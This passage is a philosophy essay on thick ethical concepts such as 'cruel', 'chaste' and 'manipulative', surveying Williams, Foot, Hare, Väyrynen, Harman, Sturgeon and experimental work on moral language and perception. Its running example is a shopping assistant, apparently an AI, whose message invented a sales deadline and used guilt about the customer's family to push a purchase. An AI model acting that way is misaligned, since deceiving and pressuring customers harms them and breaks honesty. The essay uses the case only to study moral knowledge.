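Hilary Putnam attacked the absolute conception in *Renewing Philosophy* (1992). The conception is meant to explain how people can arrive at it, which requires an account of how their thoughts come to be *about* electrons or stars. Putnam doubted that anyone could give such an account in terms free of every human point of view. Williams had conceded that explanations of belief may have to remain partly perspectival, and he thought it was enough if the absolute conception contributed to them. Putnam thought Williams couldn't concede this and still keep a sharp line between science and ethics.

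Pryor defends Williams by adopting a less ambitious reading of the contrast. For him, a subject is objective if we can explain why judgements about it are correct or mistaken without saying something empty or assuming what is in dispute. If a shopper misjudges the colour of a tie, we can explain her mistake by describing the light in the shop, and she will accept this. But to explain why the villagers were mistaken about the importance of chastity, we would have to rely on views about sex that they reject.

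This defence works well for chastity but less well for cruelty. Someone who explains that a crowd has stopped noticing an animal's pain because it is used to the spectacle assumes that the pain matters. But many people in the crowd would agree that it does if asked about their own dogs. If Putnam is right that science and ethics don't differ in the way Williams thinks, we lose his main reason for preferring the nonobjectivist model. The elder's claim to know that Mara is chaste might then fail, though people might still know, in the ordinary way, that an act is cruel.

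### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Williams draws the conclusion for which the chapter is best known from three claims:

1. People who use thick concepts without reflecting on them can have ethical knowledge.
2. Reflection characteristically unsettles or replaces such concepts.
3. Reflection doesn't, at least as things are, give people ethical knowledge that they didn't have before.
4. So reflection can destroy ethical knowledge.

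Suppose the elder's grandchildren learn how other societies live and begin to ask why girls should be judged by their chastity. They find no answer that satisfies them and stop using the word "chaste". According to Williams, they can then no longer form beliefs of the kind the elder held. He doesn't mean that the elder's true beliefs have become false, or that the elder never had knowledge. The grandchildren may ask instead whether someone acted rightly, but Williams thinks the facts don't guide the use of "right" as they guided the use of "chaste". When the grandchildren look back at the elder's judgements, they are in the same position as the anthropologist.

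Moore distinguishes Williams's cases from two more familiar ways of losing knowledge by thinking. A juggler who attends to his hands may drop the balls, and a nervous student who asks herself why she was about to write "Early Gothic" may no longer know that it is the right answer. Unlike the juggler, the grandchildren lose knowledge *that* something is so. The student may recover her answer after thinking some more, but the grandchildren can't recover their knowledge while they continue to reflect.

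A critic might accept the story about the grandchildren but say they have discovered that there was never anything to know. Whether she is right depends on what they found out. Suppose the villagers believed that unchaste girls bring bad harvests, and the grandchildren learn that this is false. If "unchaste" partly *meant* "liable to spoil the harvest", the elder's verdicts were false, like his claims about spells. But the harvest may have been only the villagers' reason for caring about chastity. In that case, the grandchildren will say that it doesn't matter who was unchaste, not that nobody was. Moore explains the loss similarly. When people come to understand that some of the beliefs that gave a concept its point are false, they stop wanting to think in those terms, but their earlier judgements can still have been true.

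Another critic might say that the grandchildren have only given up a word. They can still know who slept with whom before marriage, and perhaps that was all the elder knew. Moore agrees that if a neutral description could replace "chaste", it would be needlessly paradoxical to speak of destroying knowledge. Williams therefore needs there to be no such description, which was hard to establish even for "cruel". "Chaste" may be a worse case for him, because an outsider could probably learn much of its use from a list, even if it also covered how a girl dressed and whom she talked to. The concepts that people have actually given up may be the easiest to replace.

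A third objection is that the elder did have knowledge, but reflection could not take it away. It starts from Williams's earlier book on Descartes, where he says that knowledge is of "what is there anyway". If people in two societies both have knowledge, there must be some way to understand how their judgements fit into one world. To find it, we have to stand back from both sets of judgements and reflect on them. But we would need to retain what each side knows while we reflect, so reflection couldn't have destroyed it.

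Moore had himself argued against Williams in a 1991 paper, which assumed that nobody can explain why a judgement is knowledge without being ready to endorse it. By 2003, he thought this assumption was a mistake. Just as we can mention a word without using it, the grandchildren can talk *about* the elder's concept, and explain why the circumstances warranted his verdict, without applying the concept to anyone. This answers the objection if someone can see that a judgement is true without being able to make it. Anyone who thought that the anthropologist couldn't call the elder's statement true will reject Moore's reply too.

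Moore is less sure that the knowledge stays lost for as long as people reflect. The grandchildren could decide to take up the old word again. He answers that a thick concept commits its users to acting in certain ways, so they need some confidence in it. If people sorted one another by a distinction they believed to be genetic, and then learned that there was no such genetic difference, they could return to the old sorting only by regarding their own practice as arbitrary. But he leaves open whether going back would be impossible or only very hard. In some cases it may not be hard at all, because people can find a new point for an old concept. Someone who rejects everything the Victorians believed about chastity may still come to admire sexual restraint for reasons of her own.

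Williams doesn't recommend that people protect their ethical knowledge by avoiding reflection. He thinks that attempts to suppress reflection end in disaster, and that people who lose ethical knowledge may come to understand history and themselves better. In place of that knowledge, he thinks they need what he calls *confidence* in their ethical outlook, rather than certainty. This confidence depends on their upbringing, their institutions and how they discuss things with one another.

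### Manipulation and the local view of persuasion

The reader of the shopping assistant's message doesn't live in a hypertraditional society, since people around her constantly argue about advertising and sales tactics. But Williams doesn't claim that reflection always drives a concept out of use, and he thinks people today still have some ethical knowledge. If she applies "manipulative" with care, he can say that she knows the message was manipulative. He would add that she knows this as a member of a society with a certain view of how people may influence one another.

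That view matters less for the invented deadline than for the appeal to the family. Williams expects every ethical way of life to restrain lying, although the restraints vary. In some markets, every buyer knows that announcing a final price is a bargaining move, so a seller who does it deceives nobody. The customer on the website, however, believed the deadline was real. An observer from such a market could understand why that matters and might well condemn the assistant in his own words.

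The appeal to her family is more local. People who think that each customer should make up her own mind can easily see the mention of her family as pressure, but in a society that treats a large purchase as a decision for the whole household, the assistant may seem to have raised exactly the right consideration. People there could still object that waiting would not have let anyone down. An observer from such a society might learn to predict when the reader will say "manipulative" and agree that what she says is true, as the anthropologist does with the elder, without adopting the word.

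Reflection could unsettle "manipulative" too. Many people use it to distinguish influence that bypasses a person's reasoning from influence that works through it. Suppose psychologists found no such division, because even honest advice works partly through mood and loyalty. Some people might then give up the word, as Moore's imaginary people gave up their supposedly genetic distinction. But people seem more likely to keep it and explain its point differently, for instance as a way of objecting to those who profit from other people's mistakes. They would probably still have a use for it because hardly anyone wants to be tricked into buying things, whereas "chaste" lost much of its use when people stopped sharing the concerns behind it.

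A retailer can't avoid the reader's verdict by saying that another society accepts appeals to guilt. Williams allows us to withhold judgement on some outlooks, such as that of a medieval samurai, which nobody today could live by. He calls this the *relativism of distance*. But he denies that geographical distance is enough, because present-day societies have to deal with one another. He also thinks we should ask whether people accept an arrangement only because of the power it is supposed to justify. If customers put up with appeals to guilt because every large shop uses them, their acceptance is poor evidence that such appeals are fair.

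## The answer that what is tracked is not normative

Brandom, McDowell and Williams would all allow that someone who calls a message manipulative may know something normative. We could instead agree that the reader of the shopping assistant's message knows it was manipulative, but deny that what she knows is normative. Non-cognitivists have a general reason to say this, since they don't think evaluations report facts.

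Pekka Väyrynen's reason for this answer applies only to thick words. He thinks that "cruel" can be true of an act because of some non-evaluative property, and that speakers convey disapproval by using the word. Someone who believes in moral facts could agree with him and say that stating one requires a word like "bad."

### Foot and Hare on rudeness

Hare thought that both thick and thin words describe and evaluate, but that in a thick word the description is more firmly attached than the evaluation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Scrooge. If he uses "generous" as a criticism, people still understand him, but if he starts calling misers generous, they will think he has misunderstood the word. In a thin word such as "right", the evaluation is more firmly attached.

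Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that facts and evaluations are more closely connected than this. Her example was rudeness. If we make the evaluation explicit, the argument runs:

1. This remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect.
2. So it is rude.
3. So it is bad in a certain way.

Foot thought it inconsistent to accept the first line and deny the second. If the third follows too, anyone who accepts a plain description is committed to a condemnation, which Hare's theory doesn't allow.

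Hare replied by comparing the argument to one that uses an insult. By the same reasoning, Hans is a native of Germany, so he is a "kraut", so he deserves contempt. But nobody has to despise Hans just because she admits that he is German, and a speaker who doesn't share the contempt says "German" instead. Hare conceded that English rarely has a neutral substitute for a thick word, but he thought a speaker could make "rude" neutral by her tone of voice or with scare quotes.

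Foot had already considered people who refuse to use a word. Someone may hate the word "prune" and always say "dried plum", but the thing on her plate is still a prune. A remark may also be rude even if somebody refuses to call it that. So Hare hasn't shown that the first line could be true and the second false. He can accept this if the evaluation is *detachable*, meaning it belongs to the word "rude" and not to the claim the speaker makes with it. A neutral speaker could then make the same claim in other words, and no condemnation would follow from it.

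Foot's first step may be weaker than she and Hare assumed. A prisoner who refuses to bow to a dictator causes offence by showing that she doesn't respect him. Some people would say she was rude and right to be, but others would say she wasn't rude, because he was owed no respect. If the others are right, the first line should refer to a lack of *due* respect, and then it isn't a plain description. That would keep evaluations from following from descriptions alone, but it would also undermine Hare's view that a neutral description settles what "rude" applies to.

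### Letting attitudes guide the word

McDowell argued against disentangling on the grounds that an outsider with only such a description couldn't predict how insiders would apply the word. Hare denied this. He thought an outsider could notice how the old cases resemble one another and look for the same resemblance in new ones.

Other non-cognitivists let attitudes help to determine where a word applies. Simon Blackburn discusses the idea that "evaluation drives extension", but he uses the example of "cute" to show why he still wants to keep evaluation and extension apart. He thinks people who call grown women cute are responding to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, men with admiration or desire and women with envy or emulation. To criticise them, we must be able to identify the appearance and then object to the response. Blackburn thinks we couldn't do this if "cute" fused the appearance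 with the response.

That conclusion seems too strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who thinks the two are fused can still say that "cute" has to do with an unthreatening appearance, and that no such appearance makes it appropriate to admire an adult.

Allan Gibbard has described the evaluation as something speakers presuppose. When the Kumi, his imaginary tribe, call a killing "gopa", they take for granted that such killings are something to glory in. A visitor who rejects this can report which killings they call gopa, but will be reluctant to say either that a killing was gopa or that it wasn't.

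On views like these, the reader's disapproval may help explain how she sorts messages. A psychologist could predict her labels from the features of each message and what she minds, without deciding whether anything was wrong with the messages. A non-cognitivist can say that she knows the assistant invented a deadline and used guilt to sell something, and that her disapproval is a further response to those facts.

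### People who object to "lewd"

Väyrynen's evidence comes from people who reject the values behind a word. Some people see nothing good in sexual restraint as such, and they don't want to say "Isolde is chaste". More surprisingly, they are also reluctant to say any of the following:

- Isolde isn't chaste.
- Is Isolde chaste?
- Isolde might be chaste.
- If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan.

None of these sentences implies that Isolde is chaste. If "chaste" were true only of people whose restraint was good, someone who saw nothing good in restraint should be happy to deny that Isolde is chaste. That speaker's reluctance to deny it suggests that the praise is background content, which remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question.

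The evaluation also seems easier to set aside than an ordinary part of a word's meaning. Matti Eklund imagines someone who enjoyed a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year. She isn't hoping for something bad. Someone can also report that Pam called a show lewd without sharing her disapproval, but if he reports that Pam called Hans a "kraut", he seems to express some contempt himself. So, as a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the evaluation may be easier to separate from a thick word than from a slur.

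Linguists know several ways in which speakers communicate more than what makes their words true, but Väyrynen thinks that the familiar ones don't quite fit:

- If I answer an invitation with "I have to work", I suggest that I can't come. This is a *conversational implicature*, which listeners work out from what was said and the situation. But "I don't have to work" suggests nothing of the kind, whereas "Isolde isn't chaste" still conveys the praise of chastity.
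- "Shaq is tall but agile" conveys that his agility is unexpected. This is a *conventional implicature*, which comes from the standing meaning of "but". But speakers can't easily suspend it. It sounds odd to say that, whether or not his agility is unexpected, Shaq is tall but agile.
- "I don't regret joining the party" *presupposes* that I joined. A presupposition is normally something that listeners will readily accept, and people who object to "chaste" won't accept the praise.

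Väyrynen proposes instead that the evaluation is normally *not at issue*. When someone calls a show lewd, her main point is that the word applies to it. She takes for granted that such things tend to be bad in a certain way, though she needn't assume that her listeners agree. Everybody knows that most people who use the word accept this evaluation, so listeners expect her to accept it too.

We can accept all of this about "lewd" and still doubt it about "cruel". Väyrynen argues that people could in principle object to almost any thick word, but hardly anyone rejects the values behind "cruel", so there are few objectors whose use of the word we could study. Also, a fairly simple description, such as "an overt display of sexuality", comes close to fitting the cases of "lewd", but nobody has found one that works as well for "cruel".

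### Putting the evaluation into the meaning

The usual view is that the evaluation a thick word such as "cruel" conveys is part of what makes a sentence using it true. Defenders of this view point out that it sounds odd to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not in any way bad for being cruel. If being cruel includes being bad in some way, anyone who says this contradicts herself.

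Brent Kyle explains the evidence about "chaste" differently from Väyrynen. Just as people often take "He isn't happy" to suggest that he is unhappy, they may take "She isn't chaste" to suggest that she is unchaste, which someone who objects to the word won't want to suggest. Such a person also won't want to ask whether Isolde is chaste, or say that she might be, because doing so implies that it is possible for her to be chaste. If being chaste requires restraint to be good, and restraint isn't good, nobody can be chaste. Kyle needs two explanations where Väyrynen offers one, though it is hard to say how much this should count against him.

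He also points out that a sentence can convey one evaluation in the background and have another in its truth-conditions. Someone who asks "Is it good that Sue is moral?" takes for granted that Sue is moral, but "It is good that Sue is moral" is also true only if something is good. So even if the praise of chastity is in the background, the meaning could include further praise.

Kyle's account has the awkward consequence that if restraint isn't good, no Victorian was ever chaste, and Williams's village elder was wrong every time he called a girl chaste. Eklund avoids this by saying that the evaluation can belong to the meaning of "chaste" even if the people the word applies to aren't good in any way. He thinks some concepts are inconsistent in this sense, and that competent speakers can reject part of what such a word means.

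Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka show how an evaluation could help to fix what a word applies to. On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that:

- it is good;
- it has certain properties, which the meaning of "just" doesn't specify, that belong to it as a distribution;
- those properties make any distribution that has them good.

Suppose Ann has worked eight hours and Bea two, and their employer has £100 to divide between them. One colleague thinks equal shares make a distribution good, so he considers it just to give each of them £50. Another thinks shares should match the hours worked, so she considers it just to give Ann £80 and Bea £20. The colleagues mean the same thing by "just" but disagree about which property makes a distribution good. An outsider who knows only that the word applies to distributions can't tell which division either of them will call just. So Elstein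 and Hurka can separate the description from the evaluation and still agree with McDowell that the outsider can't predict how the word will be applied.

Their other pattern includes a smaller evaluation in the description. Roughly, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm or risk for the sake of greater goods. To apply the word, we have to judge whether the agent's goal was worth the harm or risk. Väyrynen can accept this smaller evaluation, because he denies only that the overall verdict on the act is part of the word's meaning. So even on his view, someone who knows that an act was courageous may have had to know something evaluative about its goal. The same would be true of "manipulative" if it means something like "putting *unfair* pressure on someone".

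Including an evaluation in the meaning of a term such as "cruel" does not make that evaluation a fact. Non-cognitivists can accept Elstein and Hurka's analyses and say that "good" expresses an attitude in them, as it does elsewhere.

### Concepts that may have no parts

Jonathan Dancy, Debbie Roberts and Simon Kirchin think that thick concepts are irreducibly thick, meaning that a concept like cruelty cannot be broken down into a description and an evaluation. They then have to explain what makes the concept evaluative.

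Dancy answers that thick concepts matter to action in their own right. Water matters to someone in a desert only because she is thirsty, but on his view an act's being courageous matters without any such explanation. People who have mastered the word "rude" can tell both when it applies and what difference rudeness makes in a particular case. Rudeness usually counts against an act, but sometimes it counts for nothing or even in the act's favour. However, if Williams is right that a person's reasons depend on her motivations, then courage, like water, matters to her only if she has a suitable motivation.

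Roberts begins with properties. She thinks that a concept is evaluative if it ascribes an evaluative property, and that a property is evaluative if it meets three conditions:

- it is intrinsically linked to human concerns;
- various more basic properties can each make something have it;
- none of those more basic properties guarantees it without further conditions.

Cruelty seems to qualify, but evolutionary fitness arguably does too, because people care about survival and what makes an organism fit depends on its surroundings.

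Kirchin allows a concept to be evaluative even when a speaker uses it without being for or against anything, and on his view "contorted" might be evaluative. That makes it easier to count the reader's knowledge as evaluative, but harder to conclude that it is normative in the sense that matters here, because someone can know that a branch is contorted without knowing anything about what there is reason to do.

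### Asking speakers whether they hear a contradiction

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences sound contradictory. Willemsen and Reuter (2021) instead collected other people's judgements in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*. They recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of 779, after excluding those who failed a short training round on what "contradict" means. Each participant read sentences in which a speaker, Sally, said something and then took back part of what it conveyed, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy".

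Participants rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). Some groups read sentences with thick words. Others read comparison sentences, in which Sally took back either something that followed from the meaning of her words, such as that a couch is furniture, or something she had only suggested, such as that Zoe didn't eat all the cookies when Sally had said she ate some.

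| What Sally took back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Something that followed from the meaning | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| A suggestion that holds in most contexts | 3.04 |
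| A suggestion that depends on the particular context | 2.70 |

When applied to behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "manipulative" scored 6.93. When Willemsen and Reuter pooled positive and negative words, the thick words scored significantly lower than the sentences about meaning, but much closer to them than to the suggestions. The negative words alone didn't differ significantly from the sentences about meaning.

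This is good evidence against the idea that "cruel" conveys disapproval only by an ordinary conversational implicature. It is weaker evidence against Väyrynen, who accepts that flat denials such as "cruel and not bad in any way" sound odd. In his examples, speakers suspend the evaluation ("whether or not this is a good thing"), and Willemsen and Reuter didn't test that wording. They also left out words for sexual morality and religion because people disagree about the values behind them, so the experiment couldn't show how people respond to "lewd" or "chaste". People may also rate a sentence as contradictory partly because they don't want to let Sally insult Amy and then take it back.

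Bianca Cepollaro, in her commentary on Willemsen in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, makes the more general point that both sides can explain the participants' responses. Those who think the evaluation is part of the meaning can say that participants sometimes read the words non-literally to make sense of Sally, while those who think it isn't can say that people hear the word and the evaluation together so often that they find them hard to separate.

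Later work focused on the difference between positive and negative words. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier finding that "good" is also easier to take back than "bad". But "good" has hardly any meaning apart from its evaluation, so it is risky to infer that an evaluation lies outside a word's meaning just because speakers can take it back.

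Their own explanation is that people expect one another to be reasonably decent. Someone who calls a cashier honest may mean only that he gave the right change, which is little praise. In one of their three experiments, participants read about people who either just met an expectation or exceeded it. When the behaviour only met the expectation, participants took the positive word to give little or no praise. "Cruel" has no such weaker use, because no one is expected to be at least somewhat cruel.

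### From "cruel" to a reason

Even if "cruel" partly means that something is bad in some way, we can still ask what this implies about how people should act. In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, Willemsen and Martens told 400 people about Sally, who is listing what counts for and against an option and writes "Doing this would be cruel", or the same sentence with another word in place of "cruel". Participants rated how the sentence would count, from −4 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly in favour). Negative thick words averaged −2.43 and positive ones 2.39. In a second study of about 400 people, where another person said the sentence to Sally, the averages were −2.10 and 2.39.

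These ratings show that people expect someone in Sally's position to treat cruelty as a reason, but not that cruelty is a reason. The comparison words, such as "ordinary" and "pragmatic", weren't neutral either. Their ratings averaged 1.11 when Sally wrote them herself.

In a third study, a speaker called Robin's behavior cruel and added that she wasn't saying Robin should have acted differently. Participants thought she could say this without contradicting herself. In an early version of the study that Willemsen describes, every thick word scored below the midpoint of the scale, and even lower than ordinary suggestions.

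So people apparently find it hard to call an act cruel without saying anything negative about it, but easy to call it cruel without saying that the agent should have acted differently. This makes sense if cruelty is one consideration among several. A spy may have to break a friend's heart to protect him, and we can call this cruel while thinking she had no better choice. A test of whether "cruel" implies any reason at all would need a speaker to call an act cruel and deny that there was anything to be said against it.

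### What the reliable sorter knows

Which view of meaning is right can make a large difference to what a sorter's labels mean and whether they are true. Imagine a film censor who labels 200 of 1,000 films "lewd". All 200 contain an overt display of sexuality and the other 800 don't. Suppose also that there is nothing bad about such displays. If Väyrynen is right about "lewd", all 200 labels are true, and the censor knows which films are lewd, although he is wrong to think them worse for it. If a film has to be bad in some way to be lewd, all 200 labels are false. The same censor, with the same eyesight, training and perfect consistency, then knows which films contain the displays but not that any film is lewd.

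The evaluation behind "manipulative" is presumably correct, so the reader's label can be true on either account. The accounts differ on how much she knows when she knows that it is true. If being manipulative includes being bad in some way, she can't know that the message was manipulative unless she can tell bad ways of influencing people from harmless ones, and it follows trivially that the message was bad in some way. If badness isn't part of the meaning, she can know that the message was manipulative just by recognising the kind of influence it used, but she needs further knowledge to conclude that it was bad in some way. On both accounts, she has to make an evaluative judgement to know that there was something bad about the message.

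So knowing that an act is cruel may be different from knowing that its cruelty counts against it. A boy who grew up watching dogfights might call them cruel, as everyone around him does, and think their cruelty makes them fun. On Väyrynen's view, the boy can know that the fights are cruel and be mistaken about whether that counts against them. On Kyle's view, if the boy really denies that the fights are bad in any way, he either contradicts himself or isn't using the word "cruel" literally.

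Väyrynen's view doesn't show that the boy is tracking something with no normative importance. A property can be normative even if the word for it isn't evaluative, as utilitarians think is true of producing the most happiness. Perhaps the dogs' suffering, inflicted for entertainment, is in itself a reason to stop the fights. If so, the boy reliably recognises something that is a reason without knowing that it is one. We would need an argument about suffering and reasons, not just a theory of the word "cruel", to conclude that what he tracks isn't normative.

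### How a non-cognitivist can talk of knowledge

Non-cognitivists seem unable to say that anyone *knows* that cruelty counts against an act, because they think the judgement mainly expresses an attitude. Blackburn calls his position *quasi-realism* because he wants to explain how people who hold it can still speak of moral truth much as realists do.

A minimal account of truth makes this easier. On that account, to say "It is true that the message was bad" is just to say that the message was bad, and there need not be a separate fact to which the sentence corresponds. A quasi-realist such as Blackburn or Gibbard can treat knowledge in a similar way. Suppose he agrees with the reader that the message was bad and approves of how she reached that verdict, since she noticed the trick and would have thought differently if the deadline had been real and nobody had mentioned the family. He can then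 say that she knows the message was bad, meaning that he shares her verdict and trusts her way of reaching it.

A colleague who thinks appeals to guilt are harmless will refuse to say that she knows it. The quasi-realist regards this as a moral disagreement about salesmanship, and doesn't think they could settle it by finding out whether her verdict corresponded to a normative fact.

But he denies that we need such a fact to explain why she judged as she did. He thinks the invented deadline, the mention of the family and her dislike of that sort of pressure are enough. McDowell would reply that we can't make sense of her dislike without the thought that the message deserved it. But the quasi-realist can have that thought too. He shares her dislike, and in his view, thinking that the message deserved it means endorsing that dislike.

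## Whether these verdicts are observations or quick inferences

The quasi-realist explains the reader's verdict by the message's invented deadline, its appeal to guilt and the reader's dislike of such pressure, without citing the message's badness. Gilbert Harman thought moral judgements in general can be explained this way. If he is right, a moral judgement isn't evidence of a moral fact, however immediate and reliable it is.

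### The cat and the proton

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, compares two people. One turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. The other is a physicist who, like Brandom's, sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton." Harman counts both thoughts as observations because he uses the word for any immediate judgement that someone makes in response to a situation without conscious reasoning. In this weak sense, as Harvard University's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022) points out, people can observe that something is so without knowing that it is so, and even when it is false.

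Harman's objection concerns what explains the onlooker's judgement, not its dependence on her upbringing. The physicist needs her theory too, and nobody could see children burning a cat without knowing something about petrol, fire and animals. To explain why the physicist thought of a proton, it is reasonable to assume that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail. If her training and expectations explained her thought equally well by themselves, it would be no evidence of a proton. To explain the onlooker's thought, we have to assume that the children really are burning a cat and that she has moral views which condemn this. Adding that the act really is wrong doesn't seem to help.

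Harman argues that if the children are burning the cat *because* it is wrong, their belief that it is wrong explains what they do, whether or not the belief is true. He also considers a comparison with mathematics, since numbers can't affect anyone's eyes either. But physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, and he thinks nobody needs moral assumptions to explain observations.

The Harvard notes reconstruct the argument like this:

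1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
2. Moral facts never belong to the best explanation of anything non-moral.
3. No non-moral fact ever entails a moral fact.
4. So nobody can have evidence for any moral fact.
5. So there are no moral facts.

The last step is doubtful, because there could be facts for which nobody has evidence. But even without it, the fourth line would be a problem for anyone who hopes to know moral facts by observing them. Philippa Foot might have rejected the third premise, since she thought that a plain description of a remark can entail that it is rude. Most replies concern the second premise. Brandom also needs a reply to it, because on his account a report is about something only if that thing is part of the causal chain that led to the report.

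### Whether the wrongness makes a difference

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that if the act's wrongness were irrelevant to the onlooker's judgement, she would have made the same judgement even if the act hadn't been wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, "Moral Explanations"* (2009) explains how he applies this test. If the children hadn't been doing anything wrong, they wouldn't have been engaged in pointless cruelty. They might have been stroking the cat, and then she wouldn't have condemned them, so her judgement passes. Someone who hates children and condemns whatever they enjoy would fail, because he would have called the act wrong either way.

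Harman may instead have wanted us to imagine that the children act exactly as they did and only the wrongness is missing. The onlooker would then presumably still condemn them. Sturgeon accepts this, but he points out that we are then imagining her basic moral views to be wildly mistaken. If the physicist's theory were equally mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still report a proton. So the proton fails this version of the test too.

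Harman answered in 1986 that the original test is too easy to pass. Even if wrongness depends on an act's other features and has no effects of its own, the onlooker would have judged the act differently if it hadn't been wrong. Similarly, a campfire might boil a kettle and also throw the kettle's shadow on a tent. Without the shadow, there would probably have been no fire and the kettle wouldn't have boiled, but the shadow didn't boil it. Faraci (2014), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, has a similar worry that we can't remove the wrongness without changing the non-moral features it depends on, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

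Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the resulting argument with Charles, who believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. Her conduct seems to explain his belief without any appeal to her goodness.

But that reasoning may exclude too much. It would also imply that the sounds and movements Charles perceived already explain his belief, so Alice's keeping her word explains nothing. We normally accept both explanations. Charles would have formed the same belief if Alice had kept her word through different movements, and a description of the movements alone leaves this out. Explaining his belief by her keeping her word is what Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call a *programme explanation*, which cites a property whose presence ensures that some cause or other of the right sort is there. Neil Sinclair treats moral explanations as programme explanations and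 concludes that they can't settle the dispute between expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, and their opponents. On his view, both expressivists and believers in moral facts can say that the onlooker condemned the act because it was wrong.

The reader of the shopping assistant's message passes Sturgeon's test, since she would not have applied the label to an honest message. This shows that her verdicts track something, but not that what they track is normative.

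### The case for moral perception

Some philosophers think people perceive moral facts in a more literal sense than Harman's. Sarah McGrath gives the example of Alice, who believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong. Alice gets to know Bob and Chuck, a couple who live next door, and gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship. She believes this just from being acquainted with them, not because she has discovered some feature, such as monogamy, that would make the relationship permissible according to her principles. McGrath thinks people can get moral knowledge by perception in this way, when an experience prompts a belief directly.

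Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, compares moral perception with perceiving an emotion. We see that a man is angry by seeing his scowl, and Audi thinks we can similarly perceive an injustice by seeing soldiers shoot at peaceful protesters. Our sense of the injustice is integrated with what we see and hear, so it doesn't feel like a separate thought. He need not say that we see injustice in the way we see the colour of the uniforms.

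Preston Werner holds a similar view, that a person's experience can itself present an act as wrong and is then accurate only if the act *is* wrong. This view is called "contentful moral perception", as in the title of Werner (2023), *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* He asks us to imagine two people who watch the cat burn. Both understand that it is in pain, but one lacks affective empathy and has no emotional response to its distress. The scene must feel different to them, although they see the same cat and the same fire. Werner thinks the best explanation is that only one of them perceives the wrongness.

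Such views appeal partly because they would stop a regress. If each moral belief needs another belief to justify it, the demand for justification never ends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, a perceptual experience can justify a belief without support from further beliefs, so the chain could end with the experience, as it does for beliefs about tables and chairs.

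### The case for habit

Faraci grants that moral perception may exist but denies that all moral knowledge could come from it. In his example, Norm can see that Vera is angry only because he sees her scowling and knows that her scowls go with anger. Faraci thinks the onlooker similarly needs to know some connection between burning a cat and wrongness. He calls such connections *moral bridge principles* and argues that people can't learn them by perception alone.

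His evidence is that the act would still look wrong to her if the cat were a robot and the fire a hologram. Alice would also have changed her mind about Bob and Chuck even if they had been straight actors preparing for a play. So people's moral perceptions depend on how things look to them in other respects, even when the moral property is absent.

A convincing fake bus would fool Vera too, but it would be odd to conclude that she needs a principle linking the look of a bus to buses. Faraci answers that experiencing a bus's shapes and colours may be what it is like to experience a bus. But people can experience an act's other features without experiencing the act as right or wrong, as Alice did when she first knew her neighbours and hadn't yet come to see their relationship as permissible.

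Werner has replied that this picture of perception is too intellectual, and Faraci has since accepted that Werner may well be right. A reliabilist could also reject Faraci's requirement by arguing that Norm's way of recognising anger need only be reliable. Faraci thinks it would be mysterious if Norm could reliably recognise anger without knowing how it shows, and he compares such a person to BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman.

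Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, disputes that moral properties appear in perceptual experience. He grants that people's beliefs can affect how things look to them, and that experience can present more than shapes and colours. But he thinks the case of the burning cat has a simpler explanation. Someone who believes it is wrong to cause pointless suffering has also learned to feel revulsion at it. When she sees the cat, the revulsion and the thought that this is wrong come so quickly and close together that they seem like one experience. The thought results from a habitual inference she doesn't notice, or from some other trained transition in thought.

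This would explain why the scene feels different to someone without affective empathy, and Väyrynen thinks we need the same kind of explanation elsewhere. A trained physicist's thought about the proton is immediate and reliable, and may come with a feeling of conviction that a novice lacks, but we needn't conclude that her visual experience itself presents a proton. He also describes two wine experts, Greg and Michael. Greg says he tastes various qualities and classifies a wine as fine on that basis, while Michael says he can taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no reason to credit Michael with an ability that Greg lacks, since Michael may only be making the same transition faster.

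People also respond morally to photographs, descriptions and imagined events. A street child's poverty can strike us as bad in a photograph much as it does in person. Väyrynen thinks one general capacity accounts for all these cases, whereas a believer in literal moral perception needs a special capacity for some of them. This point applies especially well to the shopping assistant, since the reader would have called the message manipulative just as quickly if a colleague had read it aloud over the phone.

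Väyrynen's last piece of evidence is how people check their moral impressions. Someone who suspects an optical illusion looks more closely or measures the lines. Someone who can't help seeing an act as wrong, but wonders whether it is, usually imagines it from another point of view or looks for a consideration she has missed. This contrast is less clear for thick words. A passer-by who thinks a man is being cruel to a howling dog may well look again to see whether he is holding a syringe.

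Robert Cowan is more sympathetic to moral perception. He describes several ways a person's moral outlook might change her perceptual experience. For instance, the sight of the cat might trigger an emotion that affects how the scene looks. But he argues that moral perception would still not be an independent source of justification, and Väyrynen agrees. If someone's beliefs shape what she perceives and those beliefs are unjustified, her experience can't justify the verdict. A sales manager who learned in his trade that appeals to family duty are harmless would see nothing wrong with the appeal in the assistant's message.

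### Moral words that people can barely see

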